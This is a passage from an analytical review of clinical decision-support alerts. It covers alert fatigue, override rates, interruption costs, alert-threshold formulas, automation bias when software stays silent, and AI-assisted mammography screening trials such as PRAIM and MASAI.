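Other hard stops have mostly worked as intended. TechTarget summarizes a review in which 11 of 15 studies found that hard stops improved the care they targeted, and half of the studies that measured patients' health found an improvement. Hard stops did better than softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared them. The Philadelphia trial shows why a hospital should also count delayed treatments, which a study of the targeted orders can miss. A hard stop is easiest to justify when almost no patient should get the order, as with an order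 for isotretinoin for a pregnant patient, since this acne drug causes severe birth defects.

### Sending the message to someone else

In Hussain and colleagues' review, the only change that appeared to increase prescribers' acceptance was matching alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists. Pop-ups aimed at prescribers had the lowest acceptance. A pharmacist can discard the irrelevant alerts and discuss the rest with the prescriber, who then gets fewer, more relevant warnings.

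However, the comparison mixes alerts on different subjects. Of the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for a change in the prescription, 15 used pop-ups for prescribers and only four sent alerts to pharmacists. The pharmacist alerts mostly covered topics such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers may simply find that advice more useful than the average drug-interaction warning.

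In Strom's control group, a pharmacist's call led to the desired response only 14% of the time, which is a reason for caution. The ten-minute limit may have missed some changes that followed a later call. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes the control as an ordinary pop-up, but Penn Medicine and Strom's interview with HealthExec describe pharmacist calls.

Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Counting only clicks on an "accept" button misses a prescriber who dismisses a warning and lowers the dose an hour later. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both clicks and chart review. Acceptance was 26%, 40% and 18% by clicks, but 41%, 66% and 47% by chart review. A hospital that measures pop-ups by clicks and pharmacist alerts by chart review will therefore bias the comparison in the pharmacists' favor.

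### Before, during or after the decision

Many interruptive alerts appear after the clinician has chosen an order, so acting on one means undoing a decision. In the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, canceling an order took at least nine clicks and a password. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) examines a passive cue that appeared earlier. When a clinician opened the order screen, the software outlined in red the checkbox of anything already ordered during the visit.

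The researchers compared the year before each change with the year after, across 184,694 patients. After adjusting for crowding, patient mix and existing trends, they estimated that unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans. The raw count fell by 39% for laboratory tests, from 4,485 to 2,731, and by 18% for scans. Duplicate drug orders, which were rare, did not change significantly.

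The study had no control group, so another change at the same time could explain part of the decrease. It also counted a duplicate only if someone later canceled one of the two orders, so it would have missed duplicates that nobody noticed.

Even so, the red outline and the Vanderbilt notice worked differently, though both were passive alerts. The outline was on the box the clinician was about to tick, and nobody had to open anything to understand it. The Vanderbilt notice was in a side panel, and the clinician had to hover over it to see the full message, which made it more like a tool that clinicians must choose to use.

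An alert can also interrupt the wrong task. Blecker and colleagues' pop-up recommended a heart-failure drug while the clinician was ordering routine blood tests, often for a patient admitted for another condition. Surgeons, as well as doctors covering for colleagues, thought acting on the recommendation was someone else's job. They wanted to dismiss the alert for themselves without removing it for the rest of the team.

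Sometimes the best time for an alert is after the drug is ordered. For a patient on candesartan who starts spironolactone, a warning when potassium begins to rise may be more useful than one at the time of prescribing. This works only if someone orders the blood test and the alert reaches whoever is then responsible for the patient.

### Snoozing repeats

A condition that triggers an alert will usually still be there an hour later. DIHI's model recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages a specialist nurse when the risk passes the threshold. The software then snoozes further pages about that patient for six hours. Duke worked with the nurses who receive the pages to lengthen the snooze from four hours. Even so, 1,437 stays at the main hospital had produced 3,966 pages by mid-April 2026, or nearly three per stay.

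The decision rule supports snoozing an alert after a nurse examines the patient. The nurse learns less from another page at that point, so the page is less likely to lead to new action. The threshold for a repeat alert should therefore rise after the examination and come back down as the examination becomes out of date.

A fixed snooze is a crude way to limit repeat alerts. If a patient's risk is 5% at eight in the morning and 40% at ten, a six-hour snooze that starts at eight delays the more important alert until two in the afternoon. Letting an alert through when the patient reaches a higher risk tier would avoid that delay. Tuttle and colleagues' simulation of muting shows how much a simple timer can lose, and ICUGuardian avoids some of that loss by repeating an alert only when a problem worsens or returns.

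A snooze can also be too short. In the North Carolina cancer clinics, a postponed smoking reminder came back after ten minutes, or whenever someone reopened the chart. It fired 2.7 times for each completion, and 12.7 times in one clinic. Staff who postponed it spent an average of 52 seconds per visit doing so and left the question unanswered, while completing it took 53 seconds.

### Speech that is still unfolding

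An assistant that listens to a consultation may have to act before a sentence is finished. Pan, Liu and You (2026), in *A Proactive EMR Assistant for Doctor-Patient Dialogue*, built one that transcribes the conversation, updates its estimate of each possible diagnosis as people speak, and suggests the next question or test. The transcript can arrive without punctuation, which can make it ambiguous. "No chest pain when climbing stairs I get breathless" could mean that the patient is breathless on the stairs or that the stairs cause no pain. When the software used pauses and wording to restore the sentence breaks, the share of correct suggestions rose from 63% to 76%.

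Its estimates can also swing sharply from one remark to the next. Pan and colleagues smooth them by averaging each new estimate with the previous one:

smoothed estimate = λ × previous smoothed estimate + (1 − λ) × new estimate

They set λ between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose λ is 0.8, the estimate for a heart attack is 10%, and the patient then mentions something that raises the unsmoothed estimate to 90% and keeps it there. The smoothed estimate is 26% after one update, 39% after two, 49% after three and 57% after four. An assistant with a 50% threshold would therefore speak three updates later than it would without smoothing. The delay prevents alerts based on a misheard phrase, but that benefit doesn't justify waiting when a condition needs action within minutes. Dangerous findings need either less smoothing or a much lower threshold.

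In the test, two people read ten scripted consultations aloud. Smoothing and related adjustments cut the number of wrong suggestions from eight to four, but these numbers are too small to rule out chance. The full system raised 48 of the 60 danger signs in the scripts (80%), and 15 of its 95 prompts (16%) were redundant. A simpler version based on fixed templates raised 70% of the danger signs, and 28% of its prompts were redundant.

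Scripted readings are easier than real consultations, where people talk over each other and change the subject. No doctor in the pilot had to read a prompt while a patient was talking, so it provides no evidence about how disruptive interruptions are. An assistant could reduce disruption by holding its prompts until the patient stops speaking. If it held them until the end of the visit, the doctor would lose the chance to ask the missing question.

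### Tools that wait for a click

An assistant that answers only when clinicians open it would avoid interruptions, but they may stop opening it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision-support tool that combines several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where doctors in one unit could use the tool while a parallel unit worked as usual. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

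Use of the tool still fell from 68% to 30% over the trial, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift has a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight. The average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which may well lead doctors to skip an optional step. But a growing queue of patients could have the same effect, and some of the decline over four weeks may be due to the novelty wearing off. Even a rested doctor who hasn't thought of sepsis has no reason to ask about it, so an on-demand tool is least likely to help with problems nobody has noticed.

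Waiting for doctors to ask does have an advantage. The odds of doctors opening SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they saved it for decisions where they expected it to help. An unprompted assistant has to infer from the record which decisions those are.

The SHAKED trial did not test unprompted advice, and a doctor too tired to open a tool may be just as quick to dismiss a pop-up. The Vanderbilt trial is closer to a direct comparison, because one group saw the message as a pop-up and the other had to look for it. Clinicians responded far more often to the pop-up. But it appeared in fewer than 4% of visits, and they might respond much less often if the software interrupted every visit.

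## What repeated alerts do to clinicians' attention

Clinicians usually respond far less to alerts that appear many times a day than they did to the rare pop-up at Vanderbilt, and researchers have proposed two explanations.

If the problem is overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they miss relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. They should then respond worst when one visit brings many alerts or the patient is complicated, and respond better when the load drops. If the problem is desensitization, repeated exposure teaches clinicians to dismiss alerts. Their responses to a new alert should start high, decline over weeks or months, and stay low even on a quiet day.

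Clinicians could become desensitized to alerts through familiarity alone or because they learn that the alerts are usually wrong. The difference matters for an assistant with a confidence gate. If false alarms are the cause, clinicians will probably keep responding to an alert that is usually right, however often it appears. If familiarity is enough, better accuracy won't prevent desensitization.

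### Evidence for overload and desensitization

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both mechanisms using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and drug interactions. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

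Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit accepted reminders at a 30% lower rate. About a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year, and the acceptance rate fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of these repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference, so alerts and complexity within a visit seem to matter more than total workload.

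The 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, so it can't show what would happen if a hospital gave the same clinician one more reminder. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have good reasons to postpone them. A lower acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean less attention. For example, a doctor who has time for only one reminder per visit accepts half of them when there are two and a third when there are three.

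The total number of accepted reminders is therefore more informative than the acceptance rate. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more reminder lowered the acceptance rate by 30%, the number accepted per visit would fall by about 8%, although the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from a 21% fall to an 8% rise. On these figures, an extra reminder adds little or nothing to the number clinicians accept, and may reduce it.

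Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization. Of the six new reminders with enough data to follow over time, only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak in responses and then a decline. Responses probably fell because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The test is weak because it covers only six reminders, and because the clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have been ignoring reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

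Other studies do suggest a lasting effect. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) linked physicians' responses to a passive prompt about depression to the number of alerts each physician had received in the previous 90 days. Most of those alerts came well before the visit in which the prompt appeared, so overload during that visit can't easily explain the link. But physicians who receive many alerts may differ in other ways. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites both this study and Ancker's as evidence that the relationship between the number of alerts and acceptance is inconsistent and nonlinear.

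Interviews suggest that both mechanisms operate, sometimes in the same person. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, spoke to 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. The doctors described three experiences:

- They failed to notice an alert at all, mostly when it was passive.
- They recognized an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest.
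- They spent so much effort working out what an alert meant that it wore them down.

The doctors complained about alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, and rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but they later went back to clicking through alerts. One said, "After a while, you desensitize yourself again."

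Some of the causes had little to do with the software. New doctors watched senior colleagues dismiss alerts and did the same, so they may bring that habit even to a well-designed alert. Alerts that went to a whole team got less attention because each doctor assumed someone else would deal with them. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, and doctors can't describe alerts they never noticed. All the alerts appear to have come from fixed rules, so the doctors may react differently to a model that is right more often.

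### Many overrides are correct

Clinicians override most alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated a pooled override rate of 80% for drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million medication alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

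A high override rate may simply mean that most alerts don't matter. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are important. A careful doctor acts on those 10 and dismisses the other 90. A doctor who picks 10 alerts at random to act on also has a 90% override rate, but misses nine of the important ones on average.

Expert review of patients' charts can tell such doctors apart, but the results vary widely. Seven studies in the 23-study review gave a separate figure for allergy alerts, and in those, experts judged 83% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interactions, the figure ranged from 0% to 84% across eight studies, though the review lists no judging criteria for the study that found 0%. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found wide variation, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3% to more than 90% of the total.

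Some of this variation reflects differences in the alerts themselves. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 medication alerts in South Korea and found only 7.3% clinically relevant, so doctors could have correctly overridden more than nine in ten of them. When a hospital removes trivial alerts, the ones that remain are riskier to override.

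Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, which had already adjusted their interaction rules to reduce false alarms. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of them appropriate. Many of the remaining overrides involved drug pairs that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or trigger serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

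The 32% judged inappropriate may be too high for the practices as a whole, because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode most. The panel also classed some drug combinations as inappropriate because of their general risk, without first reviewing the patient's chart, so it could count a combination the patient had taken safely for years as an error.

But an appropriate override doesn't always protect the patient. Clinicians selected "will monitor as recommended" for 121 of the overrides judged appropriate, and the charts showed that the monitoring took place in only 43 of them (36%). Such an override is safe only if someone orders the test, so the software could check for the order and send a reminder if it is missing.

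### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often use the term "alert fatigue" without stating how they would recognize it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one that defined the term operationally, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve of the 22 reported alert quantity and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

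One proposed definition of alert fatigue is a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. It would distinguish a careful doctor from a careless one, and a doctor who has become less attentive from one who was always skeptical of a particular alert.

Ray and colleagues say their definition still needs testing, and it has practical problems. A hospital that has shown thousands of alerts a day for ten years has no baseline from before fatigue set in. A constant, very low rate of appropriate responses would not count as fatigue, even though it might be the worst case. Someone also has to judge a sample of alerts against patients' charts repeatedly, using the same criteria each time.

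Comparing types of alert can help with the missing baseline. If clinicians override every type at about the same rate, important or not, they are probably not reading any of them. If they override one type inappropriately and handle the others well, that alert may be badly worded or they may misjudge the risk it describes. Ray and colleagues argue that explaining the danger more clearly would then do more good than reducing the number of alerts. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians as well, because they may dismiss an alert quickly out of fatigue or because they efficiently recognize a familiar message.

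### Do interruptions cause errors?

An alert can also do harm by interrupting a clinician's work, even if the clinician responds to the alert correctly. The best-known evidence comes from nurses giving drugs. For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues watched 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 doses, and compared what they saw with the patients' medication charts.

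Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 39% of drug administrations with three interruptions, but also in 25% of those with none, so interruptions were far from the only cause. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% without interruptions to 4.7% with four.

Westbrook's group later shadowed 36 physicians in an emergency department for 120 hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. A pharmacist who did not know the physicians' status reviewed their medication orders. Physicians made errors at 2.8 times the usual rate when they were interrupted while prescribing. The analysis covered only 239 orders, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.5.

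Neither study separated software alerts from other interruptions. A colleague's question about another patient takes a doctor away from the prescription, whereas a warning about the prescription keeps the doctor on the same task and may lead to a correction. Both studies were also observational, so a chaotic shift could have caused both the interruptions and the errors, although the link in the nursing study did not depend on the characteristics of the hospital or nurse.

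Experiments have been less consistent. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that found no effect. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians read heart tracings for signs of a heart attack while listening to a student present a case, and switching between the tasks did not make their readings less accurate. That study measured performance on the interrupting task, so it is better evidence that doctors can answer an alert correctly than that the interrupted task doesn't suffer.

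Working on a computer record is closer to what a clinician is doing when an alert arrives. *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* found that more interruption was associated with more errors and near errors, and that nurses could correct 68% of the errors themselves. The evidence therefore supports a positive interruption cost (K in the decision rule) but does not establish its value for software alerts.

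### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

Drug interaction warnings written for other settings often don't suit intensive care, where staff already monitor patients continuously. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts in intensive care, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. The Dutch national drug database came from outpatient care, and *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients* (Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) found that only half of the potential interactions it detected in intensive care were clinically relevant. A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested whether doctors prescribe more safely when they see only the most relevant interaction alerts.

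Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) describe the trial's protocol in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists rated the interactions in questionnaires, then met to decide which alerts to keep. They kept an alert if the drug pair needed extra monitoring or if doctors should always avoid it. The units then switched to the shorter list one at a time, in an order randomized by an independent researcher. In this stepped-wedge design, every unit eventually gets the intervention, and the units still waiting serve as controls.

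The analysis covered 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the change and 26.2 after it, a fall of 26%. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated that the change reduced these combinations by 12%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations appropriately, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

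The trial is strong evidence that a short, relevant list of alerts works, but weaker evidence that removing alerts restores attention. Five of the units already had interaction alerts and lost the irrelevant ones. The other four had none, so prescribing there could have improved simply because doctors began to receive warnings. Every unit also got training and two reports comparing its record with the others'. A fall in risky combinations in the first five units would be the most direct test, because the main change there was the removal of other warnings. The overall 12% fall combines both groups. The main outcome was the number of risky combinations given, and the trial was not designed around harm to patients.

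Other programs have less rigorous evidence. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Removing alerts that pharmacists always overrode could lower the rate this much even if their attention didn't change. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, and accept the same seven as before. To show that attention improved, the hospital would need to count how many important alerts pharmacists acted on before and after the change.

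Removing an alert can be worthwhile even if clinicians don't respond better to the remaining ones, because it saves them time. But a few of the removed alerts might have prevented harm, so the hospital has to review the cases it will no longer flag, whether an expert panel or a trained model filters the alerts.

Hospitals find it easier to avoid adding alerts than to remove old ones. Khan and Schnipper found that staff who govern alerts in Boston were reluctant to add interruptive ones, but their reviews of existing alerts led to few changes or removals. An alert officially counted as successful if it worked as designed, whether or not it helped anyone. Al Wahsh and colleagues point out that changes in clinical guidance, workflow or software can make an alert malfunction, so a hospital may later need to remove an alert that was once useful.

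### How the effect on other alerts changes the threshold

The decision rule treats a, the chance that a clinician acts on a true alert, as fixed. But if each alert makes clinicians less likely to respond to others, the cost of showing it includes the benefit lost on those others. Call that loss D. The threshold becomes:

p* = (f·C + K + D) / (a·B + f·C)

Here a and f are the response rates after the software adds the new alert.

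Suppose a doctor already has three alerts on screen during a visit, each with a 10% chance of being true and the same values as the worked example. Suppose also that a fourth alert lowers the response to every alert by 30%, the difference that Ancker and colleagues found between clinicians. The doctor now acts on 35% of true alerts instead of 50%, and on 7% of false ones instead of 10%. Together, the three original alerts lose about 4.1 units of value, so D is about 4.1. The table shows how this changes the threshold for the fourth alert.

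| Finding | Threshold without the effect on other alerts | Threshold as a fourth alert |
|---|---|---|
| Possible anaphylaxis | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| The worked example | 3% | 15% |
| The same, but the response is risky | 11% | 22% |
| Mild itching | 60% | never |

The 30% is probably too high for this purpose, since some of the difference between clinicians must come from their patients and habits. If the true effect is a tenth as large, the threshold in the worked example rises only from 3% to 4%. A hospital could narrow that range by randomly withholding a low-value alert in some visits and measuring how clinicians respond to the other alerts.

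The mechanism affects when D is large. Under overload, D depends on what else the clinician has to deal with at that moment, so the threshold for alerting should rise during a crowded visit and fall again afterwards. If clinicians instead learn from false alarms, D applies mainly to false alerts and may last for weeks. An accurate alert would then do little to reduce attention to other alerts, and a run of accurate alerts might even restore some trust.

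In either case, much of the loss affects other teams' alerts. A sepsis team that lowers its threshold will catch more sepsis, but clinicians may then ignore an allergy warning, and the sepsis team will never see that harm. If each team sets its threshold using only its own results, all of them will set it too low. The hospital therefore needs to estimate D from all the alerts a clinician receives, and a team that wants to add an alert should have to show that it is worth more than the attention it takes from the others.

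## Missed findings and what silence tells the clinician

A hospital that raises its thresholds to protect clinicians' attention will have software that stays silent more often, and clinicians draw conclusions from silence too. If the software usually warns about dangerous drug pairs and no warning appears, a prescriber may reasonably conclude that the pair is safe. Whether that is correct depends on why no warning appeared, and the screen looks the same in at least four situations:

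- Checked and clear: the software had the data it needed and estimated a probability close to zero.
- Unsure: the estimate was below the threshold but well above zero.
- Not checked: no rule or model covers the problem, or the record lacked the necessary data.
- System down: the software or its data feed had stopped working.

A snoozed alert adds another, because the patient may still be above the threshold.

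Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the software catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If it checks all 1,000 patients, about 1.2% of those without an alert have the condition. Now suppose a fault stops it from checking 100 of them. Ten of those 100 have the condition, and the software misses nine more among the 900 it does check. More than half of the missed cases are now among the unchecked patients, and a doctor looking at one of their records can't tell that the software didn't check that patient.

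Even after a completed check, silence may be only weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the condition. In the two county emergency departments, the absence of a sepsis alert lowered the probability of sepsis only from 3.7% to 2.3%. A high alert threshold makes that evidence even weaker. At the 11% threshold for a finding whose treatment is risky, the software stays silent about a patient with a 10% chance of having the condition.

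*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. It predicts that this habit will become more dangerous as clinicians trust these systems more. The prediction is theoretical, but several experiments have measured what happens when software wrongly finds nothing.

### When the software wrongly finds nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for it in medical students. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested for it in radiologists and cited an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues.

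| Task | Missed with no software | Missed when the software failed to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors, 120 medical students | 49% | 78% |
| Lung cancers on chest X-rays, 5 radiologists | 3% | 21% to 33% |
| Cancers on mammograms (Alberdi) | 54% | 79% |

Lyell and colleagues gave each student nine short cases in a simulated prescribing system, each with one clearly dangerous order. In some cases the students knew that no check was running and were advised to look drugs up in a reference. In others the software flagged the dangerous order, and the students missed only 8% of the errors. In the rest it failed to flag the dangerous order and flagged a safe one instead. The students had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the reference. The false alert may have made them more likely to miss the dangerous order, since they could easily assume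 that the flagged order was the problem in that case.

In the X-ray study, radiologists read the same 90 images in four sessions, usually months apart. Half the images showed lung cancer. The researchers faked the AI results and made 12 of them wrong, including four that labeled cancers "Normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers with no AI result, 33.0% when they believed the hospital would keep the AI result on file, 26.7% when they believed it would be deleted, and 20.7% when the result stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on images labeled abnormal. Each figure comes from only 20 readings, and the session with boxes was always last, so practice may explain some of its advantage. The radiologists also saw the word "Normal" and heard it read aloud, which is stronger reassurance than silence.

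The researchers in both experiments planned the software's mistakes, but *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a test of a commercial mammography system whose mistakes were unplanned. Three breast radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and read them again six weeks later with the software's scores and marks. The share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%. With the software, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed.

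The readers' specificity rose from 67% to 86%, so the software made them less suspicious in general. They dropped a suspicion 168 times after seeing its result, and in 111 of those cases the woman was healthy. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, a much larger share of the dropped suspicions would involve healthy women.

Readers wrongly dropped a suspicion about a woman who had cancer in 5% of readings with distorted breast tissue and 6% of those with calcium deposits. These counts, from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that this error was more common with subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than with calcium deposits. Readers did drop suspicions more often for distorted tissue overall (23% of readings, compared with 8%), but most of those women were healthy.

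Readers who rely on the software's marks may record nothing else. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2026 study, tested software called SEE-AI on images from a swallowed camera. Readers found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the software and 86.4% without it, but every lesion they recorded with the software was one it had marked. This works well if the software misses almost nothing, but readers who only confirm its marks will miss whatever it misses.

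### Adding the cost of silence to the decision rule

The decision rule gave silence a value of zero. That is correct only if clinicians who see no alert behave as they would with no software at all. Let r be how much silence lowers the chance that a clinician finds a true problem unaided, and measure a, the response to true alerts, against having no software. Silence now loses p·r·B, and the threshold becomes:

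p* = (f·C + K) / ((a + r)·B + f·C)

In the prescribing experiment, r was about 0.29. In the worked example, that value lowers the threshold from 3% to 1.9%. If clinicians act on only a tenth of true alerts, the same value lowers it from 14% to 3.8%. The second drop is probably an overestimate, because clinicians who ignore alerts are unlikely to rely on their absence.

We can calculate from the same figures how sensitive the software must be to do any good. If it catches a share s of true problems, it prevents misses in proportion to s·a, where a is the drop in the miss rate when it warns, and causes them in proportion to (1 − s)·r, where r is the rise when it fails to warn. In the prescribing experiment, a was 41 percentage points and r was 29, so the two effects balance when s is 41%. With less sensitive software, the students would have missed more errors than with no software, assuming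 they trusted it just as much.

### PRAIM: labeling only the confident cases

Breast screening in Germany has tested a design that separates some of these meanings of silence. In the screening program, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the program detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

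*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, Vara MG, scores each examination from 0 to 1 for suspicion and has a separate model and cutoff for each of its two functions. The first model, tuned to miss few cancers, labels the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The company set its cutoff on past German data so that about 60% of examinations would get the label. The second model, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The software shows this result only if the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious. A "safety net" alert then marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

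Nearly 40% of examinations get neither the label nor the alert. A radiologist who opens an unlabeled examination knows that the software did not rate it normal with high confidence, but not whether the software rated it highly suspicious or uncertain. The radiologist therefore has to search without help.

In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the software for each of 260,739 women. The software rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for the safety net and showed the alert in 2,233 of them, or about one in every 117 examinations in the group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of those alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway.

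| Per 1,000 women, adjusted | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was 17.6% higher with AI, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%. The difference in recalls could be due to chance. Much of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never spread, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could also be due to chance. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore not have helped the women who received them.

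These comparisons depend on statistical adjustment because radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations labeled normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it.

PRAIM also offers a rough test of whether the "normal" label made radiologists relax. The software scored every examination, but radiologists in the control group, who used their usual viewer, couldn't see the label. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations labeled normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 among 154,891 such examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

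The "normal" label may have caused radiologists to miss some of those 16 cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labeled normal and 30 seconds on unlabeled ones. But they sent 5.2% of the examinations labeled normal to a consensus meeting, almost the same as the control group's 5.1%. An examination's group depended on which viewer the radiologist used to submit the report, so radiologists who saw something suspicious may have switched viewers and moved those cancers into the control group. Even if the label caused all 16 misses, the safety net found many more cancers than that.

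Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labeled normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But this calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed appear only in later follow-up.

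### MASAI: cancers found between screens

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Some grow quickly and were not visible at screening, while others were visible but missed. Counting interval cancers is the most direct way to measure what screening missed, and the Swedish MASAI trial counted them in randomized groups.

The software in the MASAI trial scored mammograms from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, covering about 106,000 women.

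| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, under a headline about fewer missed cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the plausible range was 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI. The trial showed only that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, which was its aim. That is still an important result, because radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

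The difference in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but most of it comes from AI-supported screening detecting 29% more cancers, rather than from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, the gain in sensitivity overstates the benefit.

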